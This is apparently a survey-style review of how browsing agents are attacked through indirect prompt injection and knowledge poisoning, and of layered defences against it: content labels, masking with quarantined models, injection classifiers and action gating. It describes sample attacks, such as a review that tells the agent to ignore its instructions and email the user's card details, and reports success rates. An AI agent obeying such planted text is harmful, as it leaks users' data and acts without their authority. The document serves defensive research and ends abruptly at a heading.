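# Layered defences for browsing agents: page labels, retrieval filtering and limits on actions

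## How browsing agents are attacked and where a defence can sit

A browsing agent is an AI system that reads web pages and clicks, types and navigates for a user. Examples include OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity's Comet, Gemini in Google's Chrome and Anthropic's Claude for Chrome. The agent often works in the user's own browser, where the user may already be logged in to a bank, a mailbox and several shops, so it acts with the user's authority. Much of what it reads is written by strangers, such as reviewers, forum members, advertisers and the owners of unfamiliar sites. Any of them can plant instructions in that content to try to make the agent act against its user. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

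Defenders can intervene on the page, between the page and the model, or between the model and the tools it uses to act. They can also combine defences at several of these points.

### The agent's loop

Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SPIDES*, describe the basic cycle as observe-then-act. The agent observes the page and chooses an action, which the software around the model carries out. The cycle repeats until the task is done or the agent needs the user. The model bases each choice on its context, which contains the developer's standing rules, the user's request, and the record of earlier pages and actions.

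*LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026), a benchmark for agents with tools, expresses the same cycle in symbols. The context C has four parts: developer rules, the user's request, the agent's own history, and observations from outside. A function Γ combines all four into a single prompt, even though only the rules and the request come from people the agent should obey. The model Π turns the prompt into a proposed action, u = Π(Γ(C)). A gate P then takes the context and the proposed action and returns allow, review or block. In an undefended agent, the gate allows nearly everything.

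A page can enter the model's context as a text snapshot or a screenshot. A snapshot lists the page's elements, such as buttons, each with its name and a code like e12 that the agent can use to refer to it. A screenshot is a picture, which a model with vision interprets. The choice of format affects what a stranger can put before the model. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven products in January and February 2026. All seven read text that the user had scrolled out of view, and ChatGPT Atlas and Claude for Chrome also read elements that the page hid from human readers.

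Hidden text matters because it contains most planted instructions. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed about 15,300 injections on 11,700 pages. Roughly 70% were in parts of the page that a browser never displays, such as comments and metadata. The team then had 13 models summarise pages containing injections. Compliance was highest, at 8%, among smaller models that received the page as plain text. It fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the format preserved the page's structure. The search relied on known phrases, so it would have missed injections in less familiar wording. The summary test also doesn't show how much harm an injection could do through an agent with access to a mailbox, which has more to misuse than a model that writes summaries.

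### Why the model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

Older software had a similar problem, SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form field and the database runs it. Programmers largely solved it with parameterised queries, which fix in advance what is command and what is data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025), David C argues that language models have no equivalent. A model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all the text so far, and nothing in that process fixes which passages are commands and which are data. On this view, developers may never fully eliminate prompt injection. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after the security term for a privileged program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges.

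Developers wrap each passage in tags that name its source, such as user or tool output, and train the model to give tool output no authority. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether the model keeps these sources distinct internally. They wrapped identical passages in different tags and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise the tag from the model's internal activity. They then applied it to a conversation about gardening in the open model gpt-oss-20b. For passages written like the model's own reasoning, the probe gave an average probability of 85% that they were reasoning under the correct tags, and 83% with no tags. The figure was again 85% when the researchers wrapped the whole conversation in user tags, so style affected the probe's result more than the tags did.

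The same confusion predicts successful attacks. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out private data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probe found the least confusion to 70% where it found the most. Tags leave a trace in the model that the probe learned from, so better training might strengthen the tags. But Ye and colleagues think current defences mostly teach models to recognise familiar attacks, which gives little protection against unfamiliar ones.

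### One shop page, three places to stop the attack

Zverev and colleagues illustrate the problem with a shop page. It shows a pair of earbuds for £79, the latest customer review, and the last four digits of the user's saved payment card. The reviewer gives five stars and then tells the agent to drop its earlier instructions and email an outside address.

Suppose the user has asked whether the earbuds are worth buying. The agent observes the page as a snapshot that lists the product, the review and the card on neighbouring lines. The shop wrote the product line, a stranger wrote the review, and the card details are private, but the model receives all three in the same form. When it chooses an action, it may treat the review as an opinion about earbuds and answer the question. But if it treats the review as an order, it proposes to open the user's mailbox and write a message. The software executes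 the proposal in the logged-in session, and the email goes out under the user's name, possibly with the card details in it. A different review might have made the agent place an order with the saved card.

The shop could have acted first, because it knows which parts of the page customers write and can label them in the page's code. Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, count content as untrusted when the page's owner cannot vouch for it, which covers reviews and also listings that the shop pulls in from other companies. Their scheme assumes an honest owner. This limits where it works, because an attacker can run an entire site as well as post on a trusted one or control an advertising frame within it, and the owner of a phishing page cannot be expected to label it usefully.

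Site owners plant most of the injections that researchers have found. Khodayari and colleagues traced 78% to the site operator's own content, 20% to material that platforms host for others, such as job postings, and only 1.4% to comments and similar posts. Many operators were trying to keep automated scrapers away from their content, so these shares are weak evidence of who would attack a shopper.

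A second defence can sit between the page and the agent's context. Software at this point can remove the review, mark it as outside material, or screen it for signs of an attack. This doesn't require the shop's cooperation, but without page labels the software has to judge the text by its content. A mistake lets the instruction through or discards a review that the user wanted the agent to read.

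The last place to put a defence is between the proposed email and the mailbox. A rule there can block the email because the user asked about earbuds and gave no permission to send mail, so it does not need to identify the review as hostile. But the model has already read the review by then, and blocking the email does not correct a bad recommendation.

### Four ways to fail the user

In the email case, the stranger's instruction hijacks the agent, which drops the user's task for another. Zverev and colleagues distinguish this from data injection, where the attacker supplies false facts on which the user's own task depends. For example, a review might claim that the manufacturer has recalled the earbuds and sells a different pair as the replacement. An agent that accepts the claim can buy the wrong product while still following the user's request, and a filter looking for commands would find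 none. Roesner and Kohlbrenner give an example in which a user visits a phishing site that shows a false telephone number for a bank. The agent may recognise the fraud at the time, but the number can remain in its chat history, and the agent can repeat it weeks later in answer to an innocent question.

Private data can also leak, with or without an attacker. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a page that embeds a frame from another site. The user asks the agent to write a summary of the page into a text box on that page. The agent summarises everything it sees, including the frame's private contents, so the site hosting the page receives data it had no right to see.

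The remaining failure is an action the user never authorised. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) measures cases in which the task requires only reading, but the agent reaches a consent screen on a second site and grants access to an account. The harm can outlast the browsing session because whoever receives this access may keep it until the user notices and revokes it.

These failures overlap because hijacking and false data can lead to leaks and unauthorised actions. A layer that blocks a leak or an unauthorised action can still leave the agent hijacked and able to try something else.

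### Prompt injection and knowledge poisoning

A separate body of research covers false data in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a system answers a question from documents that it fetches at query time. The retriever converts the question and every document into lists of numbers, scores each document by its similarity to the question, and passes the k highest-scoring documents to the model. In knowledge poisoning, an attacker plants false documents in the collection so that the system gives the answer the attacker wants.

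*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) introduced the attack. Planting five texts for each target question in a collection of about 2.7 million produced the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions in one dataset. A planted text works only if the retriever selects it and the model then relies on it. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes its attack from prompt injection because it plants false statements in the content rather than instructions. The attack changes only what the model reads, not its training.

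Most of the evidence on retrieval concerns poisoning. In *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sorted 64 papers on attacks by the point where the attacker first intervenes. They placed 42 under knowledge poisoning and only one under instructions in retrieved text. The count somewhat understates work on instructions, because several of the poisoning papers study planted documents that contain commands. Even so, good results in this literature mainly show that a defence protects against false answers. A browsing agent needs that protection, but it also has to resist instructions in retrieved text, such as a command to click.

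### Why the same-origin policy does not contain the agent

Browsers already keep sites apart through the same-origin policy, which prevents a script on one origin from reading data from another. An origin is the scheme, host and port of a web address, so the same shop reached over http and over https counts as two origins. If a user has a bank and a malicious site open at the same time, the malicious site's code cannot see the account balance. The policy does not stop the user from copying the balance and pasting it into the malicious site, since the user presumably means to do so.

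An agent copies and pastes without that deliberate choice. Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to the agent's interaction history, which keeps what it read on one site available when it types on the next. No script crosses the boundary between the sites, so the browser's check is never triggered. Roesner and Kohlbrenner conclude that when an agent can see across origins, the same-origin policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to injection. They carried out a complete data theft against ChatGPT Atlas in agent mode. Gemini in Chrome, Claude for Chrome and Comet had the access needed for such a theft, but refused the simple injection the researchers tried.

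*Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), an article from the security firm Trail of Bits, recommends extending the same-origin policy to agents. Zverev and colleagues object that this would miss some attacks and block some legitimate tasks. The hostile review and the saved card share the shop's origin, so an agent could copy the card details into a public comment without crossing any boundary. The policy would also get in the way of a user who wants laptop specifications from several retailers in one note, because the agent has to carry data between sites. An origin identifies only the site that data came from, not who wrote a particular paragraph or whether the user wanted the data to move.

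### Measuring an attack, and the question for layered defences

Researchers usually report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts in a test that reach the attacker's goal. Definitions of success vary, so a 97% rate for false answers cannot be compared directly with a 20% rate for harmful actions. Zou and colleagues measure the share of target questions to which the system gives the attacker's answer. Zhao and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the planted content influenced the run and the attacker's concrete goal came about, which excludes ordinary mistakes. Under that stricter definition, the same agent had ASRs between 10.7% and 29.6% across five models.

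ASR also depends on who is attacking. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and changes the attack to suit, while a fixed test set repeats attacks written earlier, often against other systems. A low ASR on a fixed set is therefore weak evidence that a defence will stop an adaptive attacker. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) applied adaptive attacks to 12 defences, most of which had near-zero ASRs in their original evaluations, and raised ASR above 90% for most of them. Two of the defences work through the prompt. One marks text with delimiters, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted content. ASR for these two rose from as low as 1% on a fixed set to over 95% under adaptive attack.

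Nasr and colleagues attacked each defence separately, so their results don't show how a combination would fare. Zhao and colleagues combined two layers, a filter on incoming text and an authorisation check on each tool call. With one model, the pair intercepted every attack in their benchmark that would otherwise have reached its goal, but the check alone might have done as well. To find out, a tester has to switch the layers on and off, which is called layer ablation. Let a₁ and a₂ be the ASRs with each layer alone, and a₁₂ the ASR with both. Stacking reduces successful attacks only if a₁₂ is lower than the smaller of a₁ and a₂. For security, this has to hold against an attacker who knows that both layers are there. Combining layers is worthwhile only if it reduces harm enough, compared with the best single layer, to justify the extra cost and interruptions.

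## The case for labelling untrusted content on the page

The shop knows which text on its page came from strangers, but the browser can identify only the origin, which is the same for the price, the review and the saved card. Zverev and colleagues argue that any rule for the whole origin will be too loose or too strict. If the agent trusts everything from the shop, a malicious review can trigger a purchase. If it trusts nothing, the user has to approve every order. Privacy rules have the same problem, because a single list of permitted readers would have to cover both public reviews and private account details. They conclude that security rules need a label on each element, and that only the site's operator can supply it.

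Nikolić and colleagues start from the defences that offer guarantees, which keep untrusted content away from the model that plans the agent's actions. An agent that calls tools such as "send email" can plan from the tools' descriptions without reading any emails. A browsing agent has to read the page to find the buttons, so it also reads text written by strangers, such as reviews. Labels would let software show the agent the buttons and hide the reviews. The agent would lose little if, as Nikolić and colleagues believe, most tasks require only the location of strangers' text on the page and not its content.

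Sites already do similar work for other reasons. OpenAI asks site owners to add ARIA tags, which describe page elements to screen readers, so that ChatGPT Atlas can operate their pages more reliably. Many sites also send browsers a Content Security Policy, which limits the scripts a page may run. Nikolić and colleagues propose that sites mark trust boundaries in much the same way.

### How Untrusted Content Masking works

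In Untrusted Content Masking, the site owner adds an attribute, `data-untrusted`, to every element that holds outside content. When the page loads, a script hides the contents of these elements and shows a placeholder for each, which is a name the owner chose plus a number, such as `merchant-name:3`. The script also masks outside content that appears later. The agent still sees the layout, the buttons and the trusted text. It can click a masked link if the task requires it, but clicking does not reveal the hidden words.

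When a task depends on what strangers wrote, the agent can question a quarantined model, which reads untrusted content but has no tools. The agent picks one placeholder, asks a question in ordinary language and fixes the form of the answer in advance: yes or no, a whole number, a decimal, a date, or one choice from a list of at most ten. The quarantined model may write out its reasoning, but the software discards that and passes on the answer only if it fits the chosen form. The agent can ask at most five questions about each element during a task, which makes it hard to extract hidden text one letter at a time.

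On the shop page, the agent would see the earbuds, the £79 price and a placeholder for the review. It could have the quarantined model classify the review as positive, negative or neutral, and the model would return "positive". The reviewer's order to email an outside address cannot reach the agent, because none of the three permitted answers can express it.

Nikolić and colleagues assume that an attacker whose text reaches a model controls everything the model outputs. Even then, a hijacked quarantined model can only return answers the agent allowed, so this protection does not depend on the quarantined model resisting the attack.

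### What the tests found

The first tests measured whether masked agents could still do useful work. Nikolić and colleagues built ten websites, including a bank, a shop and a forum. They labelled every element and wrote ten tasks for each site. Half of the 100 tasks needed only trusted content, such as sorting products by name. The other half needed something from a masked region, such as an account number from past transactions.

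Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 completed about as many tasks with masking as without it. Masking raised the median cost of a task to between 1.05 and 1.84 times that of an undefended agent, depending on the model and the kind of task. About 15% of tasks cost less with masking, which Nikolić and colleagues attribute to the agent having less clutter to look through.

Sites built for an experiment may be easier to label than real ones, so the team also tested GitLab, a platform where programmers store and discuss code. They labelled its pages by hand and used 41 task templates from WebArena, an existing benchmark. The agents solved most of these tasks, but four templates needed free text that the quarantined model could not return, such as the name of a project's main contributor. The team therefore let an agent that declared a task unsolvable request a text answer, which the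 user had to approve, edit or reject before the agent saw it. With this fallback, masked agents did as well as undefended ones, but whenever an agent uses it, protection depends on the user noticing a malicious answer.

None of these pages contained attacks. To test security, Nikolić and colleagues used WASP, a benchmark that plants injections in GitLab issues. Its original attacks no longer worked on recent models, so the team strengthened them and ran them against Claude Sonnet 4. The attacks succeeded 17% of the time with no defence, 8% with a defensive prompt from WASP, and never with masking.

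The benchmark has only 12 attacker goals, and the first two figures are each uncertain by 8 percentage points, so they are weak evidence that the prompt helped. Stronger attacks could also raise both figures. The zero has firmer support because the design prevents the agent from ever reading the planted text. But it holds only if the labels are correct, and it covers only attacks that try to pass instructions to the agent.

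### Adding a list of permitted readers

Untrusted Content Masking leaves the saved card in view because the shop can vouch for the card details, so they count as trusted. The scheme has no label for information that is accurate but private. SPIDES, Zverev and colleagues' system, adds one. Each element has a label (I, R). The integrity mark I is trusted if the operator can vouch for the content and untrusted otherwise. The reader list R names who may receive the content and can include the user and any set of web origins. Content is public if R contains the user and every origin.

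The operator does not have to label every element, because an element without its own label inherits one from the nearest labelled element enclosing it. If no enclosing element has a label, SPIDES treats the element as trusted and public. On the shop page, the operator labels the product section as trusted, and the heading with the price inherits that label. The review is in the same section, so the operator overrides the inherited label by labelling the review as untrusted. The operator also gives the card details a reader list containing only the user and shop.com.

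SPIDES also keeps a label for the agent's context, written (I_ctx, R_ctx), which starts as trusted and public. It hides a piece of the page if showing it would make the context's label stricter. In symbols, it hides content labelled (I, R) when

(I_ctx = trusted and I = untrusted) or R_ctx ⊄ R.

At the start, the review meets the first condition because it is untrusted and the context is still trusted. The card details meet the second because the context's reader list includes every origin and theirs includes only one. The agent therefore sees the variables `[var_2]` in place of the review text and `[var_3]` in place of the card details.

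The agent can send a variable to a quarantined model, as in Untrusted Content Masking. In SPIDES, the answer can be free text because the system stores it as another hidden variable. The agent can also request to inspect a variable. Inspecting `[var_3]` reveals the card details and shrinks the context's reader list to the user and shop.com, while the review remains hidden. Inspecting the review would make the context untrusted. The context's label never becomes less strict, and SPIDES uses it to determine which later actions need the user's approval.

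The labels also have to survive the conversion of the page into a text snapshot. Playwright, the browser-control software that SPIDES uses, often merges several page elements into one line, which could put a stranger's text under a trusted label. Zverev and colleagues modified Playwright to record which label applies to each stretch of text. The reader lists are still limited because they name whole origins. A list that allows shop.com to receive card details cannot distinguish the shop's checkout from its public review form.

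### The WebMCP hint

Browser makers are testing a simpler label as part of WebMCP, a proposed browser interface led by Google and Microsoft. A page that uses WebMCP registers some of its functions, such as searching a catalogue, as tools that an agent can call directly instead of clicking through the page. Chrome for Developers (2026) recommends that site owners add `untrustedContentHint` to tools that return content from users or external sources. It also recommends `consequentialHint` for actions such as payments, so that the agent or browser can ask the user to confirm them.

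The hint is less precise than a label on each element. Chromium (2026), the open-source project on which Chrome is built, says it indicates that a tool's output may contain untrusted content. If a shop's tool returns the price and the reviews together, one hint covers both. The shop would have to return them through separate tools for the agent to know which part strangers wrote.

The hint also leaves the content visible. Chrome for Developers (2026) advises agent developers to spotlight hinted output, which means wrapping the text in tags or encoding it, and instructing the model to treat it as data. Chrome considers tags appropriate for low-risk uses and encoding for high-risk ones. Both depend on the model following the instruction, and delimiters failed against Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks. Chrome's sample instruction also classifies everything WebMCP returns as untrusted, in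 which case the hint adds little. A developer could use the hint more effectively by sending hinted output to a quarantined model.

The Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP* is still a draft and is not on the Standards Track of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the main standards body for the web. Google announced in Chrome for Developers' *15 updates from Google I/O 2026* (2026) that a trial on live sites would start in Chrome 149. In *WebMCP connects the Web to AI Assistants and Agents*, Nabors (2026) reported that the trial would run through Chrome 156 and that ChatGPT's built-in browser also supported the interface. An unofficial guide, *WebMCP*, also lists a trial in Microsoft Edge.

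The proposal does not yet have broad support. On 26 October 2026, the W3C's Technical Architecture Group (TAG), which reviews proposals for their effect on the web as a whole, published interim comments in W3C TAG's *Incubation* (2026). The group saw value in WebMCP but listed concerns to address before release, and its members had not agreed on how much each one mattered. One concern was that sites would describe their functions to agents in a form that people and screen readers could not access. Mozilla was discussing changes that might win its support. As of the August meeting recorded in W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026), the privacy reviewers had not responded officially and the threat model was still a draft.

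The team behind WebKit, Safari's browser engine, opposes WebMCP. *Agents and closing gaps with existing semantics*, on hidde.blog, reports that the team would rather improve HTML and ARIA, which serve people as well as agents. Labels on page elements would fit that approach better than hints on tools.

Dominic Farolino, a Google engineer who works on WebMCP, told the W3C TAG in August that developers had registered JavaScript tools about 172 million times in Chrome's trial. That count isn't broken down by whether the tools return strangers' text or carry the hint, so it can't be used to measure how widely the hint has been adopted. Farolino also argued that no web interface could stop an agent from entering personal information on the wrong site, and that this protection had to come from another layer.

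### Sites that do not label

Page labels protect the agent's user, but the site owner has to do the work. Search Engine Journal notes that Chrome's guidance places a security obligation on websites as well as on agents. The initial work may be modest, since Nikolić and colleagues labelled GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit by hand with 15 to 30 CSS selectors per site. A selector is a rule that matches every element of a given kind, such as the body of every review. Someone also has to update the selectors when a site changes. Zverev and colleagues acknowledge that deployment takes this extra work, but argue that it would not be a significant burden for most operators because many already provide similar information for accessibility.

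If an honest owner does not label a site, software can try to infer the labels. Nikolić and colleagues first removed everything from the page that a stranger could have used to influence the result. They replaced text with a note of its length, anonymised links and images, and kept the tags and class names that show how the page is built. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 this stripped page, along with a short description of the site and examples of untrusted content. The model proposed selectors over three rounds, and the team compared the results with their own labels.

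The comparison grouped elements by type, so all the review titles on a page might count as one group. In the table below, the first three columns of figures are shares of the groups that either the model or the team marked as untrusted. The last column, calculated from those figures, shows the share of the groups the team marked that the model missed.

| Site | Marked by both | Marked only by the model | Missed by the model | Share of the team's groups missed |
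|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booking.com | 78.4% | 15.8% | 5.8% | about 7% |
| Reddit | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0% |
| GitLab | 72.4% | 19.2% | 8.5% | about 10.5% |

Marking too much hides trusted content, so the agent has to ask more questions about it. Missing a group is more serious, because the agent can read whatever strangers write there. A single missed group could expose the same kind of text on every page that uses it, and an attacker needs only one such place. Inferred labels could extend masking to many more sites, but on two of the three sites tested they would not provide the guarantee that correct labels do.

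### Wrong labels and dishonest owners

Owners who do label their pages can also make mistakes. Nikolić and colleagues tested the effect of wrongly marking the GitLab issue description, where WASP plants its injections, as trusted. The attacks then succeeded 6% of the time (±5 percentage points), close to the 8% for the defensive prompt. The agent's instructions still warned that web content might be malicious, which may explain why the rate did not return to 17%. But the labels no longer guaranteed protection, which again depended on the model not following the injected instructions.

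A forgotten label has the same effect as a wrong one. The script in Untrusted Content Masking hides only the elements the owner marked. SPIDES treats an element on a trusted site as trusted if neither it nor anything enclosing it has a label. WebMCP's hints default to false, according to specification.website's *WebMCP*, so a missing hint gives the agent no warning. A developer who adds a comment section and forgets to label it would expose the agent in all three cases. With SPIDES, an operator can reduce this risk by marking a large container as untrusted, since new elements inside it inherit the mark.

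The Model Context Protocol, a separate standard for connecting models to tools, treats a tool as potentially destructive unless its description indicates otherwise. A more cautious default for pages would likewise treat unlabelled text as untrusted, but would also hide most of the content on sites that had not adopted labels.

A dishonest site owner can label a page falsely. Model Context Protocol (2026) requires software to distrust tool descriptions unless they come from a trusted server. WebMCP has the same problem, because a hostile site can leave out `untrustedContentHint`. Chrome for Developers warns that a site can also put instructions in a tool's name or description, and the hint covers only the tool's output.

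Nikolić and colleagues defend their reliance on honest site owners by arguing that every guarantee depends on trusting someone, and that visiting a malicious site is unsafe with or without masking. They point out that 3,000 domains receive half of all internet traffic, and that established organisations with a reputation to protect run most of them. They suggest that an agent could use masking on an approved list of sites and less certain defences elsewhere.

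The comparison with ordinary browsing understates the problem, because the same-origin policy restricts a hostile page's code but not an agent that obeys the page. Half of all traffic also goes to sites outside those 3,000 domains, possibly including the unfamiliar shops a user might send an agent to compare. Masking would offer no guarantee on those sites.

SPIDES handles dishonest site owners with a list of trusted origins, which the user maintains and can start from a public reputation database. It ignores labels from all other sites and treats their content as untrusted and public, so a phishing page cannot gain trust by labelling itself as safe. But if the user adds a dishonest site to the list, its owner can mark hostile text as trusted, and if the user leaves out their bank, SPIDES treats the account details there as public.

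### False data in a well-typed answer

A review can be false even when the labels are correct and the owner is honest. If it contains the false recall claim, the quarantined model will correctly return "yes" when the agent checks whether the review mentions a recall. That answer has the right form and contains no instruction, but it can mislead the agent.

Nikolić and colleagues limit this problem by sending each review to the quarantined model separately. An instruction hidden in one review can change the model's answer about that review but not about the others. An attacker would need to control a substantial share of a product's reviews to change the agent's overall impression of it. This helps more when the agent is counting opinions than when its decision depends on a single fact.

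The risk is greater when the agent uses these answers to decide where to act. In one example from Nikolić and colleagues, the user asks the agent to invite a coworker to a code project called dotfiles. The project names are masked, so the agent queries the quarantined model about each project in turn and stops at the first yes. If the model wrongly returns yes for an attacker's project, the agent sends the invitation for that project instead. This attack is harder than an ordinary injection because the attacker would have to anticipate the task and influence the model using only a project name. Nikolić and colleagues suggest querying the model about all the candidates at once and treating more than one yes as a sign of tampering.

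In Zverev and colleagues' own tests of Untrusted Content Masking, attacks using false data succeeded 43% to 63% of the time, depending on the model. SPIDES marks the context as untrusted when the agent inspects a stranger's text, which restricts what the agent can do next without the user's approval. Nikolić and colleagues also recommend setting rules for the agent's actions and asking the user to confirm sensitive ones.

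## The case for filtering what the agent retrieves and reads

Most sites have no page labels, and nothing obliges their owners to add any. A filter that the browser's maker installs once covers all of these sites, including unfamiliar shops, phishing pages and forums whose owners don't know about prompt injection. *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter designed for this situation. The researchers trust only the agent and treat everything from the web as suspect, whether the attacker owns the whole site or has posted one comment on it.

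Without labels, though, software has to infer which text is hostile from other clues, such as how the page displays a passage, how the passage is worded, where it came from, or how strongly it influences the agent. A filter misses attacks that lack the clues it checks for.

### Text that people cannot see

The simplest sign of an injection is that a human reader could not have seen the text. About 87% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found were hidden, either by the page's styling or in comments and metadata. When the team loaded the live pages in January 2026, they could see only 236 of the 4,608 injections placed in ordinary page elements. Most of the others were concealed, and about a third were no longer on the page.

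A filter can drop comments and metadata, then measure the remaining elements to find text that is one pixel high, nearly matches the background colour, or sits underneath another element. These checks don't depend on the text's content, so they work equally well in any language and against wording that nobody has seen before. The browser already has the measurements because it needs them to draw the page.

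However, many pages hide text for good reasons. *BrowseSafe* lists screen-reader descriptions and form fields that carry security codes as examples. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) found that most hidden text on the code-sharing site GitHub was notes to human editors, disabled text and markers for software tools. The researchers therefore used language models to judge each hidden passage. A browsing agent could delete most such notes without harm, but it may need the screen-reader descriptions to find the right button. A crude filter that deletes text outside the visible window would also delete everything the user has not yet scrolled to.

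The check has no effect on an attack in plain sight. The hostile earbuds review is visible to every shopper, so it passes.

### Classifiers that look for instructions

An injection classifier is a model trained to tell planted instructions from ordinary text. It gives each page or passage a score, and the filter blocks anything above a threshold. Recall is the share of attacks it flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. Researchers often combine the two in the F1 score:

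F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect classifier scores 1. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but raises the false-positive rate, the share of harmless pages the filter flags.

Websites are full of harmless instructions, such as "add to basket" and "enter your card number", so a classifier has to recognise commands aimed at the agent and against the user rather than flag every command. Some classifiers rely on familiar English phrasing. *AgentShield* (2026) tested two ready-made classifiers on 284 attacks and 177 harmless prompts in several languages. On Kurdish and Arabic text, false-positive rates were close to 100%. Attacks written in the style of the surrounding document are also hard to detect. According to *PARSE* (2026), which studied agents that read professional documents, Meta's Llama Guard 4 responds strongly to openly unsafe content but cannot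 detect an attack that imitates legitimate professional text.

More context can help a classifier. *WebAgentGuard* (2026) builds training examples from the user's instruction, a screenshot and the page's text. A classifier with all three could flag an order to send an email as unrelated to a question about earbuds. Other classifiers, such as *SnapGuard* (2026), use only the screenshot. *SnapGuard* reached an F1 score of 0.75 in 1.81 seconds, compared with 0.71 for GPT-4o with a detection prompt.

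### BrowseSafe

Perplexity published BrowseSafe with researchers from Purdue University in November 2025. Earlier benchmarks mostly used single lines of hostile text, which are easier to spot than an instruction buried in a full web page. For BrowseSafe, Zhang and colleagues used 100,000 anonymised outputs from a browser agent with millions of users to build 14,719 realistic pages, and kept 3,680 of them for testing.

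To make a page, they took text from a real website, anonymised it and wrapped it in one of eight styles of HTML. They then added distractors, which are harmless features, such as comments and hidden form fields, that resemble the places where attacks are hidden. Both the clean and the attacked pages had distractors, so a classifier could not succeed by treating every hidden field as an attack. Finally, they added instructions to the attacked pages, some of them in hidden elements. For the others, a language model rewrote a visible paragraph, list item or footer so that the attack matched the page's subject.

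The team tested specialised safety classifiers, general-purpose models prompted to detect attacks, and their own classifier, an open Qwen3 model they trained on the benchmark's training pages. The table gives the best-scoring setting for each model.

| Detector | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard-2, 86 million parameters (Meta) | 0.360 | 0.983 | 0.221 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b (OpenAI) | 0.796 | 0.994 | 0.664 |
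| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.810 | 0.760 | 0.866 |
| GPT-5 | 0.855 | 0.930 | 0.792 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.863 | 0.935 | 0.801 |
| BrowseSafe classifier | 0.904 | 0.978 | 0.841 |

PromptGuard-2 was rarely wrong when it flagged a page, but it missed almost four attacks in five. Haiku 4.5 caught slightly more attacks than BrowseSafe but raised many more false alarms. BrowseSafe's median time was under one second, and GPT-5's was about two. Sonnet 4.5 took 23 to 36 seconds, which is too long to wait at every step of a browsing task. Sonnet also refused to classify hundreds of pages, and the researchers counted each refusal as a detection.

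BrowseSafe still missed about one attack in six. It also had an advantage because its training pages were made in the same way as the test pages, and Zhang and colleagues expect most of the other models would match or beat it after the same training. When they left some hiding places out of the training data and tested on those, the F1 score fell to 0.788, but there was no such drop on unfamiliar websites.

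Across more than 20 detectors, average balanced accuracy (the mean of accuracy on attacked pages and accuracy on clean pages) was about 90% on pages with no distractors and 81% on pages with three. The first figure is rough because only 44 pages had no distractors. Balanced accuracy was 91% for attacks in HTML comments but about 75% for attacks written into visible paragraphs. The detectors were therefore best at finding attacks that a hidden-text check would have removed anyway, which reduces the benefit of using both defences.

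### The layers BrowseSafe recommends

The classifier is one part of a larger design. Developers first mark every tool that can return outside content, including web, email and calendar tools. Whenever the agent uses one of these tools, the system extracts the raw content and discards any model-written summary, because the summary might omit the attack or might already have been influenced by it.

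The system then cuts long pages into chunks and classifies them in parallel while the agent plans its next step. If the classifier flags any chunk, the system blocks the whole page. This rule is cautious, but each extra chunk increases the chance of a false alarm. The rule can also miss an attack that is split across chunks if each part looks harmless on its own.

Zhang and colleagues recommend sending uncertain cases to a slower reasoning model. If that model lets the page through, any software that checks the agent's later tool calls should become stricter. When the system blocks a page, it gives the agent a short notice in place of the content, so the agent can change course and tell the user. The notice leaves out the hostile text because the agent might follow it while trying to explain the danger.

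The published scores are for the classifier alone, so they don't measure how often the full design would have kept an agent from harm, or what each other layer adds. The design doesn't cover attacks in images.

### Newer detectors

Later work has overtaken BrowseSafe's scores. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a larger benchmark from the same company and university. It has 38,675 pairs of pages, identical except that one page in each pair contains an injection. Most of the injections (32,187) came from live websites that a deployed browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026.

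The team used the pairs to train BrowseSafe-Guard, a much smaller text classifier with 0.8 billion parameters. It learned to score each attacked page above its clean counterpart, so it could not rely on differences in topic or layout. Its F1 score was 0.983 on HTML, with false alarms on 1.35% of clean pages. On the accessibility tree, a text snapshot of the page, its F1 was 0.930, with false alarms on 5.77% of clean pages. The best general-purpose model, GPT-6 Astra, scored about 0.915 on both formats but flagged roughly 14% of clean pages. Claude Opus 5.5 raised false alarms on fewer than 5%, but its F1 was no higher than 0.865.

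The original BrowseSafe classifier is not in the main comparison, so 0.904 and 0.983 come from different tests. The newer test may be harder, since Haiku 4.5 scored about 0.81 on the first test and 0.74 on the HTML pages of the newer one.

BrowseSafe-Guard's score probably still overstates how well it would do against unfamiliar attacks. Its training and test pages come from the same collection, which includes an injection only if an existing classifier or a list of 25 text patterns flagged the page and three frontier models then confirmed it with at least four of six votes. The test therefore leaves out attacks that all these tools missed. About 96% of the included injections are worded as explicit commands.

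Another test by Chen and colleagues provides the strongest argument for a separate filter. They had 15 models classify attacked pages and, in separate runs, carry out ordinary tasks on the same pages. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model recognised it as an attack when asked to look for one. A model can evidently detect an injection and still follow it while doing another task, so a separate check would have caught many of these attacks.

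### Spotlighting

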